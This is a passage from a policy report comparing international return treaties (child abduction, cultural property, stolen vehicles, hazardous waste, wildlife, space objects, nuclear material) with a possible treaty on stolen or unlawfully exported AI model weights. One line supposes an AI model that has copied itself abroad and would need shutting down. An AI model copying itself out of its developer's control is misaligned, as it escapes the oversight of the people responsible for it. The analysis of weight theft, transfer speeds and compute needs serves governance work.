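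This run suggests that naming a country has little effect on its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Parental Child Abduction (IPCA)*, threats to trade or economic benefits, together with high-level diplomacy, appear to have preceded the resolution of some cases, but State Department officials have generally preferred diplomacy. It is difficult to tell what would have happened without the threats or the diplomacy. In 2025, 256 abducted children returned to the United States, 75 of them from countries that have no treaty arrangement with it.

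### When the parent is fleeing violence

*Nowhere in the world to run* (2025), from the American newsroom The 19th, reports that hundreds of American mothers have tried to escape allegedly abusive partners overseas by going home, and that those partners then sued them under the Convention. It argues that a treaty meant to reunite mothers with their children now often separates them.

The figures support this criticism. In 2021, 75 per cent of the people who took a child were mothers, and 94 per cent of those mothers were the child's main carer or shared that role. A return order therefore often leaves a mother to choose between going back to the country where the other parent lives and parting from her child. The figures do not show how many of these mothers were fleeing violence.

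Defenders of the Convention can point to the grave-risk exception. In 2021 courts relied on it, alone or with other grounds, in 107 cases. That was 45 per cent of the refusals whose reasons were known, up from 25 per cent in 2015, and about one in twenty of all applications with a known outcome. Nobody knows how many other parents raised grave risk and lost, because the study recorded only the exceptions that led to a refusal.

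The law firm Hunters (2026) writes that English courts once read the exception very narrowly but now better understand the psychological harm that abuse does to a parent, and through the parent to the children. The firm acted for a mother who had brought two children from California. The judge in that case refused a return because the proposed protections would not have reduced the risk enough.

A second reply is that the home country can protect people too. The father in the Norwegian case argued that returning would damage his mental health, and he raised concerns about the mother's ability to cope. The judge found some risk, but not a grave one. The judge was entitled to assume that Norwegian authorities protect children as well as English ones do, and the Norwegian authorities' files showed that they had worked closely with the family.

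This assumption doesn't always hold. In *Re A and B*, as reported by Solicitors Journal, a mother had kept two children in England after a Christmas holiday and alleged that their father, in Cyprus, had abused all three of them. He denied the claims, which no court had tested. He offered undertakings, which are promises to the court about his behaviour, but an expert on Cypriot law advised that the family court there does not recognise them. The judge also thought that orders to keep away could not deal with the subtle control the mother described, and he refused the return.

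His method shows how hard it is to be both quick and fair. Without holding a trial on the alleged abuse, he disregarded the claims of child sexual abuse as unsubstantiated, assumed that the other risks were as serious as they could be, and asked whether the children would be safe enough. An innocent father can lose under this approach, and so can a truthful mother if a court accepts protections that later fail. A full trial would reduce both dangers but take much longer, and the children would meanwhile be settling in the new country.

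The risk of harm to a parent can outweigh a child's wishes. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a 14-year-old boy who wanted to go home to Florida after his mother kept him in Scotland. It held that judges must be free to weigh a child's wishes when they decide whether a situation would be intolerable. But it refused the return because there was a real risk that his mother would take her own life if separated from her sons (Solicitors Journal's *In the Petition of DM*).

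These British decisions show that the exception can protect a family, but not how reliably other countries' courts apply it. The replies to the critics are strongest when the home country has working courts and will enforce the promises made to secure a return. Otherwise, the critics have the better argument. The Hague Conference appears to consider the matter unsettled, and held its second forum on domestic violence in Brazil in October 2025.

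### Why the court leaves custody alone

The Convention depends on keeping two decisions separate. The court in the country where the child is being kept decides which country should hear the custody dispute, and the court in the child's home country normally decides who gets custody. Under Article 19, a return order is not a ruling on the merits of custody.

This removes much of the reason for taking a child abroad, because a parent who expects a better result from a foreign judge gains little if that judge must send the case back. It also means the case is heard where most of the evidence is, since the child's teachers, doctors and relatives are usually in the country the child left.

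A narrow question is also quicker to answer, because a judge can establish where a child lived and whether the other parent agreed to the move without hearing everything about the marriage. The grave-risk exception is the hardest to keep narrow because it draws the court towards the child's welfare. Refusals took an average of 268 days in 2021, compared with 197 for court-ordered returns, although harder cases would probably take longer under any rule.

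Separating the return decision from the custody decision makes it easier for countries with different family laws to cooperate. A judge can order a return without deciding that the applicant is the better parent or that the other country has the better law. But the judge has to trust the foreign court to hear the case properly, and the parent who took the child suffers if it doesn't.

The home court will let some returned children leave again with the parent who took them. The Convention accepts this so that the right court decides. The English judge sent the baby back to Norway without choosing between her parents, which is now for the Norwegian courts to do.

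## Treaties that return, take back or destroy goods

Treaties about goods allow more outcomes than the child abduction convention, under which a judge either orders a return or refuses one. An owner may get a stolen car or statue back, the country that exported illegal waste may have to take it back, or the authorities may destroy the goods where they are.

Who wants the goods also varies. A country that has lost a statue wants it back, while the collector who bought it wants to keep it. A country that has received illegal waste wants it removed, and the exporter would rather not pay to take it back. A stolen AI model would resemble the statue, since whoever held it would probably want to keep it. It might also be dangerous, which makes the waste treaties relevant too.

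### Cultural objects

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted its convention on 14 November 1970. The convention works between governments. Under Article 7, the state of origin can ask another party to recover and return an object stolen from a museum, a public monument or a similar institution, if the institution had listed the object in its inventory. *The 1970 Convention on the Means of Prohibiting and Preventing the Illicit*, a summary by the heritage protection organisation Blue Shield, explains that the object must also have entered the other country after the convention took effect in both states.

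The requesting state pays for the evidence and the delivery. It must also pay "just compensation" to an innocent purchaser or to anyone with valid title. Article 7 sets no deadline for making or complying with a request.

The inventory rule leaves a large gap because it does not cover objects looted from previously unknown tombs, which no museum has listed. Article 7 also requires states to stop their museums from acquiring illegally exported objects, but only through measures "consistent with national legislation". Pachauri, who writes about the plunder of India's art treasures, concludes that the article depends on how effective that legislation is.

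The 1970 convention also did little about private law. In some legal systems an honest buyer can become the owner of stolen goods. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts private-law rules, calls the protection of such buyers one of the chief obstacles to international agreement. UNESCO asked it to draft a second treaty, the UNIDROIT convention of 1995, which has been in force since 1 July 1998.

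Under Article 3 of the 1995 UNIDROIT Convention, anyone who possesses a stolen cultural object must return it, even if they bought it honestly. The owner can go to court without waiting for a government to act. The claim must be made within three years of the claimant learning where the object is and who has it, and within 50 years of the theft. The 50-year limit does not apply to objects from public collections or from identified monuments and archaeological sites, though a country may declare a limit of 75 years or more for those.

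Article 4 entitles the buyer to fair and reasonable compensation, but only if the buyer neither knew nor should have known that the object was stolen and can prove having taken proper care when buying it. A court looks at the price, who the seller was, and whether the buyer consulted any reasonably accessible register of stolen objects.

The convention treats illegal export separately from theft. An owner who smuggles his own painting abroad has stolen nothing, so there is nobody to give it back to. UNIDROIT's 1993 draft distinguished the "restitution" of stolen objects from the "return" of illegally exported ones, and the final text kept the distinction. Only a state can claim an illegally exported object. It must show that the export significantly harmed a listed interest, such as the object's preservation or its traditional use by an indigenous community, or that the object is of significant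 cultural importance to the state. The same periods of three and 50 years apply.

The requesting state pays the cost of return and compensates a possessor who had no reason to know of the illegal export. If the state agrees, the possessor can keep ownership instead of taking compensation, but the object must still go back to its country of origin. A court need not order a return if the export would no longer be illegal or, in most cases, if the object left during its maker's lifetime or within 50 years of the maker's death.

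An AI treaty would probably need the same two kinds of claim: one for stolen property, such as weights taken by a developer's engineer, and one for breaches of a government's rules where nothing was stolen, such as a developer moving its own model abroad without a licence.

Compensation is the most awkward part of both conventions, because a poor country may have to pay to recover property stolen from it. Without compensation, the whole loss would fall on a buyer who did nothing wrong, and states whose laws protect such buyers would have less reason to join. The 1995 convention's test of proper care seems a fair compromise, but governments were slow to join. By February 2012, more than 13 years after it took effect, the convention had 32 parties.

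### Stolen vehicles and aircraft

Mexico and the United States first agreed to return stolen vehicles to each other in 1936. Under that treaty, the owner's embassy sent a request with documents supporting the claim, and the authorities delivered the vehicle to whomever the embassy named. In *Message to the Senate Transmitting the United States-Mexico Convention*, Reagan (1981) called the treaty inadequate for law enforcement and asked senators to approve a replacement, which entered into force on 28 June 1983.

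The 1936 treaty established the principle of mutual help, but only in very general terms, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties with Belize, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala and Panama* (2000). Its replacement added procedures. According to the U.S. Consulate General in Ciudad Juarez's *Recovery of Stolen Vehicles*, an American owner who wants a car back from Mexico needs the original title or an official verification of it, and the verification must be certified, translated into Spanish and notarised.

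The United States then used the Mexican treaty as a model for agreements with the five countries in the committee's title. The U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Guatemala for Return of Stolen, Robbed, Embezzled or Appropriated Vehicles* (1998) includes a State Department explanation of each article, and describes its deadlines as stricter than the Mexican treaty's. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Police or customs officers who find a vehicle that seems to come from the other country have 30 days to notify that country's central authority.
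2. The other country has 60 days from receiving the notice to request the vehicle's return.
3. The country holding the vehicle has 30 days to decide whether the request meets the treaty's requirements.
4. If it does, the authorities have 15 days to make the vehicle available, and the owner then has at least 90 days to collect it.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the owner can collect the vehicle about 135 days after the police find it. Until then, the authorities must store it safely and prevent anyone from altering its identification numbers. They generally may not drive, auction or dismantle it. A country that rejects a request must give its reasons in writing, and the other side gets one chance to correct any fixable problem.

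The person who wants the vehicle back pays the reasonable costs of towing, storage, transport and translation before collecting it. The host country can't charge import duties or fines as a condition of return. It owes nothing for damage that occurs in its custody if it has followed the treaty.

A country may delay returning a vehicle while it is evidence in a criminal case, although the authorities must use photographs or other substitutes where they can. It may also delay during a lawsuit over ownership, and its duty to return the vehicle ends if a court awards it to someone else. It may keep a vehicle that is subject to forfeiture because the owner was complicit in a crime there, and it has no duty to return one that nobody requests within the 60 days.

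The committee's report describes two provisions that would be useful in a treaty on AI models. One of the five treaties does not require a car stolen from an American in a third country to be returned to the United States if the third country has already asked for it. A protocol to the Belize treaty rules out any presumption of theft when someone presents proper American customs papers showing that the car was legally exported. By analogy, an export licence could protect a company that had moved a model lawfully.

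### Waste that the exporter must take back

Before hazardous or household waste leaves a country, the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, as published on the UN treaty portal InforMEA, requires the exporting side to notify the importing state and any state on the route, and the importing state to agree in writing. Article 9 treats a shipment as illegal traffic if it is sent without notification or consent, if consent was obtained by fraud, if the shipment differs materially from its documents, or if it results in deliberate dumping.

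The convention then assigns responsibility for the clean-up according to who was at fault. If the exporter or the company that produced the waste was at fault, the exporting state must make sure that one of them takes the waste back, or take it back itself if necessary. If that is impracticable, the exporting state must make sure that the waste is disposed of in another way that complies with the convention. It has 30 days after learning of the illegal traffic to do this, unless the states involved agree on a different period. None of the parties concerned may obstruct the waste's return.

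If the importer or the disposal company was at fault, the importing state must have the waste disposed of safely, also within 30 days. If nobody can establish who was at fault, the states concerned must cooperate to dispose of it as soon as possible, in either country or elsewhere.

A different duty applies to lawful shipments. If a consented shipment can't be completed under the contract, and nobody can find another safe way to dispose of the waste, Article 8 gives the exporting state 90 days to ensure that the exporter takes it back. Article 9 has no separate provision on costs, but whoever has to take back the waste would normally pay. An importing or transit state can also require insurance, a bond or another guarantee before the waste travels.

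Returning Canadian waste from the Philippines took far longer than 30 days. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company shipped 103 containers to Manila, labelled as plastic for recycling, but customs officers found household rubbish inside. Canada argued for years that it lacked the legal power to make the company take the waste back. The Philippine government set a deadline and recalled its ambassador in May 2019 after Canada missed it. The Philippines had already dealt with the contents of 34 containers. A ship left with the other 69 on 31 May and reached the Vancouver area on 29 June, and an incinerator in nearby Burnaby burned the waste. The Canadian government paid for the voyage.

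The Philippines eventually got rid of the waste, but diplomatic pressure seems to have contributed more to this than the 30-day rule. Canada also had difficulty acting against the company. This shows why a government that promises other states it will remove something needs domestic laws that let it make private companies cooperate, or the money and staff to do the job itself.

### Modified organisms and wildlife

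*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, regulates trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Under Article 25, a movement is illegal if it violates a party's domestic measures for carrying out the protocol. The affected country may then ask the country of origin to dispose of the organisms at its own expense, "by repatriation or destruction, as appropriate".

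Article 25 sets no deadline and doesn't specify who decides which remedy is appropriate. It gives the affected country a right to ask for a remedy but doesn't expressly oblige the other country to agree. Parties must at least report illegal movements to the Biosafety Clearing-House, a shared information system, so other governments can learn of them.

Under the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, or CITES, the country that seizes illegally traded specimens decides what happens to them. Article VIII requires each party to provide for their confiscation or their return to the exporting state. A confiscated live animal or plant goes first to the seizing country's management authority, the office that handles CITES permits. After consulting the exporting state, that office either returns the specimen at that state's expense or sends it to a rescue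 centre or another suitable place. The convention sets no deadline. A country may have its own rules for recovering the costs of confiscation.

A CITES resolution, *Confiscation of specimens exported or re-exported in violation of the Convention*, warns that returned specimens may re-enter illegal trade unless the countries involved take steps to prevent it. The same could happen to an AI model returned to a developer who had sent it abroad unlawfully, or whose security was still too weak to stop another theft.

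It may also be unclear which country should receive the animal. In 2002 traders sent four young gorillas from Nigeria to Taiping Zoo in Malaysia with papers that falsely described them as bred in captivity. Malaysia confiscated them and in 2004 sent them to a zoo in Pretoria, although Cameroon, where they had probably been caught, wanted them. They reached a Cameroonian sanctuary at the end of 2007. CITES names the state of export as the destination for a return. That was Nigeria, but the gorillas had apparently been brought there from another country. A stolen model could also pass through servers in several countries before anyone found it.

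### Space objects and nuclear material

Some treaties provide for returns even when no one has broken a rule. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement on the Rescue of Astronauts, the Return of Astronauts* (1967) covers satellites, rockets and their parts as well as astronauts. It opened for signature on 22 April 1968. According to the page on the treaty by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, negotiations began in 1962 and the agreement entered into force in December 1968.

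Under Article 5, a country that learns that a space object has come down on its territory must notify the launching state and the UN Secretary-General. If the launching state asks, the country must take practicable steps to recover the object, and must return it or hold it for collection. The launching state must supply identifying data before the object is returned, if asked, and it pays for the recovery and return. The article sets no deadline.

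The rule changes for hazardous objects. If the country where the object fell has reason to believe that it is dangerous, it may notify the launching state. The launching state must then immediately take effective steps, under that country's direction and control, to remove the danger. The article requires the launching state to pay for recovery and return, but doesn't specify who pays for removing a hazard.

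That omission matters when the country where the debris fell does the work itself. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian and American teams searched for the pieces for months. Canada claimed about C$6 million, relying mainly on a separate 1972 convention on liability for damage by space objects. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, but the two countries did not publicly settle what the law required.

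The hazard clause would suit an AI model that had copied itself abroad, because the host state would not have to identify a thief before asking for help. The developer's engineers, who probably know the model best, could help shut it down while the host state controlled their work on its territory. Applying the clause to AI in this way is an inference from the space agreement.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, requires parties to help one another recover stolen nuclear material as far as is feasible, and to coordinate the return of stolen or missing material. The states involved work out the details, and the article on cooperation sets no deadline for return.

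Under Article 18 of the 2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, a country that seizes radioactive material after an offence must first make it safe and hold it under international safeguards. Once any legal proceedings are over, or sooner if international law requires it, the country must consult the other countries concerned and return the material. It may return it to the country it belongs to, the country of the person or company that owns it, or the country it was stolen from. If national law forbids the return or the countries agree otherwise, the country that seized the material may keep it for peaceful use.

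Making the object safe before deciding who gets it would also suit an AI model whose ownership is in dispute.

### Return or destruction

The Cartagena Protocol offers the plainest choice, between repatriation and destruction. The Basel Convention makes return the default and allows disposal elsewhere only if return is impracticable. Its term "disposal" is broader than destruction and includes landfill, burning and some recycling. CITES lets the seizing country choose between returning a live specimen and sending it to a rescue centre, and Article VIII doesn't mention killing it. The parties' later guidance on confiscated live animals lists captivity, release into the wild and euthanasia as options.

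The cultural conventions do not offer this choice, because destroying the object would defeat their purpose. Governments accept destruction more readily when the owner loses little or the object could do harm. A copied model can meet both conditions, since the developer usually still has the original and the copy could do harm. Article 25 is therefore a better starting point for AI than the rules on statues or cars, though it would need a deadline and a clear rule on who decides.

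The waste and biosafety treaties are an imperfect precedent because they mostly help countries that want to get rid of something, while a host state may want to keep a stolen frontier model. The state could also agree to destroy the model but keep a copy.

| Treaty | Trigger | Claimant | Remedy | Deadline | Who pays | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO 1970, Article 7 | Theft of an inventoried object from a museum, monument or similar institution | State of origin | Recovery and return | None | Requesting state, including compensation to an innocent buyer | Import before the convention bound both states |
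| UNIDROIT 1995, stolen objects | Theft | Owner, including a state | Restitution | Claim within 3 years of locating the object and its possessor, and usually 50 years of the theft | Claimant compensates a careful buyer, unless the seller can be made to pay | Claim out of time |
| UNIDROIT 1995, illegal exports | Breach of a law on exporting cultural objects | State of origin | Return | Claim within 3 years of locating the object and its possessor, and 50 years of the export | Requesting state | Export no longer illegal, most recent works |
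| US–Guatemala vehicle treaty, modelled on US–Mexico | Theft or embezzlement of a documented vehicle or aircraft | The other state, for the owner | Return | 30 days to decide on a request, then 15 to release | Person seeking return | Criminal evidence, ownership dispute, forfeiture, late request |
| Basel, Article 9, exporter at fault | Illegal waste shipment | No formal claim needed once the exporting state is informed | Take-back, or other disposal | 30 days, unless the states agree otherwise | Exporter or producer, or the exporting state if it acts itself (implied) | Return impracticable |
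| Cartagena, Article 25 | Illegal movement of modified organisms | Affected state | Repatriation or destruction | None | State of origin | None listed |
| CITES, Article VIII, live specimens | Confiscation after illegal trade | None needed, as the seizing state decides | Return, rescue centre or other suitable place | None | Exporting state, if the specimen goes back there | None listed |
| Space objects agreement, Article 5 | Object lands outside the launching state | Launching state for return, host state for a hazard | Return, or removal of the danger | None for return, immediate action on a hazard | Launching state for recovery and return | Recovery only as far as practicable |
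| Nuclear terrorism convention, Article 18 | Seizure of radioactive material after an offence | State of ownership or theft, after consultation | Make safe, then return | After legal proceedings, or sooner if the law requires | Not set in Article 18 | Law forbids return, or the states agree otherwise |

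## What changes when the thing moved can be copied

When the Mexican authorities return a stolen car to its American owner, the thief no longer has it, but if they returned a stolen AI model, the thief might still have a copy, because anyone who can open the file of weights can duplicate it. The treaties on children and goods depend on several unstated assumptions, most of which don't hold for AI models.

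### Where the old assumptions fail

A return order names one child or one vehicle, and the case ends when the child or vehicle gets home. A model, however, may exist in any number of identical copies. Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how widely models can be copied. By mid-2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, were based on Qwen. Alibaba allows this copying, but stolen weights would be just as easy to copy.

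Recovering nine out of ten stolen cars is a good result, but deleting nine out of ten stolen copies of an AI system may achieve very little, because the tenth works just as well and its holder can copy it again.

The copies may also be in several countries at once, which a child cannot be. A model's state of origin might have to apply to five or six countries, and a refusal by any one of them could keep the model in use.

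Someone who hands over a drive full of model weights may still have a copy, unlike a collector who gives up a statue.

Owners of cars and statues can usually recognise their property, helped by identification numbers and museum inventories. A weights file is harder to recognise because it looks much like any other very large file and its holder can alter it. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, compress it, merge it with another model or prune it (remove some of the weights), according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A retrained or compressed model may work almost as well as the original, whereas melting down a bronze to hide it destroys most of its value.

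### How quickly a model moves

Children and goods also take time to move. The Canadian rubbish that the Philippines sent back spent about four weeks at sea.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill a file of about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A fully used link of 10 gigabits a second would send it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. In the six weeks that a child abduction court is expected to take, that link could send about 4,500 copies, one after another. The table gives the same calculation for slower links. These figures are calculated from assumed sizes and speeds and do not describe any real theft.

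| Link speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Copies sent in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 3 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 450 |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | about 4,500 |

The assumed size is realistic. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but the company stores most of them in about half a byte each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second. The slowest speed in the table comes from the earlier example of a hardware limit on a developer's own storage. Such a limit protects the weights only until they leave that storage, because the thief can then copy them over a faster link.

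Few thieves would want 4,500 copies of a model. A spy agency or company that steals one has good reason to keep it from everyone else, so it may hold only a handful of copies, which gives a treaty some chance of working. But a return fails if the thief keeps even one copy. An AI treaty would therefore probably need a way to freeze the suspected servers within hours, before anyone had decided who was right. The child abduction convention already provides for provisional measures, but an AI treaty would depend on them far more.

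### What is left of return, reversion and shutdown

A developer that still has the original model has lost only control over who else can run it. Handing back a copy does not restore that control, whereas returning a child to a parent does reverse the parent's loss. A treaty on AI systems therefore has to rely mainly on deletion and shutdown.

Copies also complicate shutdown, because halting a server stops only the model running there. Another copy may be stored on a drive in the next room, and the authorities would have to delete it too or keep it away from any machine that could run it. Showing that no copy remains is also much harder than showing that a child has been returned.

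Reversion works better for shares than for model weights. A company has one set of shares, so a government can make a buyer give them up, as China did with Meta. However, a buyer that had held a model's weights for several months could surrender the shares and keep a copy of the weights.

Return still matters if the thief has destroyed the owner's copy. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who tried to extort money from Romania's land registry agency, failed, and wiped the entire registry database and its backups. If a developer suffered the same attack, the thief might hold the only remaining copy of its model, and the developer would need it back as much as a museum needs back a stolen statue.

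The thief may also have taken hardware. The owner would want it back because servers are expensive and a drive can hold other secrets besides the weights, and the procedure for stolen vehicles would suit it fairly well. In a criminal case, the copy of the model may be evidence of what the defendant took. The authorities might then have to seal one copy until the trial ended and delete the rest, so the host state would keep the model for longer.

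### No child, no home, and a host with something to gain

The child's welfare is much of the reason for the abduction convention and the basis of its most important exception. Judges in countries with very different family laws can agree that a child should not suffer. For a stolen model, a court would instead have to weigh the owner's property, public safety and the security interests of two governments, and states are much less likely to agree about those. With no child involved, however, a judge can order a copy destroyed.

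An AI model's developer may be incorporated in one country, train the model in a second and run it from data centres in several others, so states would first have to agree on which of them could ask for it back.

The biggest difference may be that the host state has its own interest in keeping the model. The British government gained nothing from having a Norwegian baby in England, but it could gain a good deal from a foreign frontier model. According to Just Security, an adversary with the weights could modify the model for malicious purposes or study it to develop competing systems. Some of these gains would remain after the weights were deleted. Engineers could spend a month distilling the model into one of their own, then truthfully report that they had erased every copy of the original.

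Suspicion about this kind of gain is already affecting relations between the United States and China. Uren reports that in July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale, and the Treasury secretary said sanctions would be an option. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Even if he is right, two governments that disagree about what one has taken from the other would find it hard to cooperate on a return.

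A reluctant host state could also be slow. Uren cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute, published that month, that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the gap in general capability at about a year, using older data. If a request to delete a frontier model took almost seven months, as the average child abduction case did, anyone might be able to download something about as capable by the time the model was deleted. The owner would still have a grievance, but the deletion would do less for public safety.

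### Weights that anyone can download

Once weights are public, no order can recall them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models have "no undo button". On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models.

When a developer lawfully publishes its own weights, there is nothing to return. The hard case is when a thief publishes stolen weights, because there would be no single host state to ask for their return, and many of the people who downloaded the file would not have known it was stolen.

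Altered versions make this worse. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, people can disable a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. Tse and colleagues add that only one skilled team has to do this, because it can upload the result for everyone else.

Analysts therefore tend to look at where people get models and where they run them. Tse and colleagues call hosting platforms and the businesses that deploy models the "main remaining levers". Platforms could check who is downloading a model, and both could monitor how people use it. But the restrictions attached to a model do not reliably carry over to altered versions that people upload. The framework's admission that a release cannot be reversed is more persuasive because three of its contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models with a commercial interest in continuing to release them.

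Khawam also thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

Governments and developers have more control over models that have not yet been released. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets China's proposed export controls of October 2026 as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models if it chooses. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights. Neither export controls nor testing before release would recover copies of a model that others already have.

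MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks governments can do more. He argues that a user of outlawed weights would have to get them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban could reach all of these. The ban would push the model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, which most companies would avoid. He thinks the real gap is offshore facilities, and that the remedy is cooperation with other countries, particularly China.

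He is probably right about ordinary businesses. But a determined user can download the model once, from any site in the world, and then no longer needs the platform. The user may still need a cloud company, depending on how much computing power the model requires.

### Does a copy need a data centre?

There is a good argument that a model can still be contained after it has been copied. A copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running a frontier model takes far more computing power than most people have. If most copies are useless to their holders, officials could monitor large computing clusters and worry less about stray files.

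Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of someone repurposing the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud facilities with GPUs, the processors that run large models. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions that offered them.

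However, the requirement is smaller than a "large cluster". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, explains that the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. But all the weights normally have to be in memory, and that largely determines the hardware. A user's post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, summarising guidance from the makers of a program called vLLM, gives the minimum as eight Nvidia B300 processors or sixteen B200s. Eight B300s fit in a single server, and Dell lists one of its servers as compatible.

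A service with heavy traffic would need several such machines, but a criminal group or a small laboratory might need only one, and it would not have to rent it. Uren reports that Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Engineers can reduce the requirement further by compressing the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits and accepting some loss of quality. *Kimi K2.5*, a set of online notes by the developer quochuydev, reports that an earlier Moonshot model of that name shrinks from about one terabyte to about 247 gigabytes at 1.8 bits per weight. That would fit in the memory of a powerful workstation. Such notes are weak evidence, and a heavily compressed model may be slower and less accurate. Kimi K3 also has less room for compression, because Moonshot had already reduced most of its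 weights to about four bits before release.

Someone who can't buy a suitable server can rent one, perhaps in a third country. Rented computing is also easier for a government to stop, if the cloud company knows which customer is running the model and is willing to act. Gomes notes that people who face chip restrictions turn to foreign clouds or smuggling. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors since October 2024.

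He also points to falling costs. The price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This probably overstates how much a thief would save, since much of the fall presumably came from smaller and better models, and a stolen model stays the same size unless someone compresses it. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which would halve the thief's bill in about two years.

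Computing power therefore limits how widely people can use a stolen model more than whether they can use it at all. This limit is still valuable because anyone running thousands of copies at once would need a data centre that the authorities could find. Gomes would go further and build checks into chips to confirm what the chips were running, though he accepts that older chips and the scale of the task are obstacles. None of this would do much against a government that runs stolen weights in its own data centres.

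## Which movements would be wrongful, who could claim, and grounds for refusal

A host state is unlikely to search a data centre or delete a model until someone explains why the model should not be there. No treaty defines when moving AI weights is wrongful, but a definition could be modelled on the child abduction convention, under which a removal is wrongful if it breaches rights that someone was actually exercising.

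By analogy, moving a model would be wrongful if a copy of its weights reached another state without the consent of the person entitled to control them, or in breach of a licensing rule then in force in the state of origin. Someone must also have controlled the weights until then. That condition excludes models that their developers lawfully published, but it should not protect a thief who uploads stolen weights and then claims they are public.

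Keeping a model can be as wrongful as moving it. Suppose a foreign bank runs a model on its own servers under a two-year contract. The weights arrived lawfully, but if the bank keeps them after the contract ends, it is much like a parent who doesn't bring a child back from a holiday. The definition should also cover models made by altering the taken weights, or a thief could avoid it by training the model for another day.

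"Entitled to control" is a safer phrase than "owner", because a court deciding who owns a model could get drawn into disputes about its training data. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics used to train Claude, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic says the training was fair use. Whichever side is right, the dispute does not give someone who stole the weights a better claim to them.

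### Stolen weights

Most countries already have laws that apply to the theft of an AI system, including laws protecting trade secrets. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property obliges its members to provide this protection. Information qualifies if it is secret, if its secrecy gives it commercial value, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed frontier model fit this description well. Hacking, bribery and breach of confidence are typical unlawful ways of getting a secret, but American and EU law generally allow people to work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully.

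Under computer-crime law, liability depends on how the thief gained access. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". That covers an outsider who breaks into a developer's network, but it is a poor fit for an employee who already has access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information from a computer do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing that access. An engineer whose job includes handling weights might therefore steal a trade secret without committing that offence. A treaty would do better to define wrongful movement by whether the engineer had permission to take the weights away.

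The "reasonable steps" test would cause trouble in a treaty because a thief could argue that the developer's security was too weak for the weights to count as a secret. Experts could argue about this for months, since the leading American developers reportedly stand at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale. The vehicle treaties don't require the owner to have locked the car. A treaty on models could also omit this test and leave careless developers to domestic security rules.

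### Unlicensed exports

When a developer sends its own model abroad, there is no theft, so the transfer is wrongful only if it breaks the state of origin's export rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that added model weights to the US export control list. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

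The US does not appear to have replaced it with another entry for weights. American officials can still use general controls on dangerous end uses and letters to individual companies, like the ones Anthropic received in 2026. The EU's list of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) doesn't appear to have an entry for the weights of general-purpose models either. China's draft catalogue of October 2026 would cover large language models by name.

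Where a list has no such entry, officials must fit weights into older categories. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that a model may count as "software" or as "technology". Unlisted software generally needs a licence only if it is specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a missile part. Technology must be "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained on a missile maker's own data might meet these tests, but a general-purpose model probably wouldn't, even if it could write guidance software.

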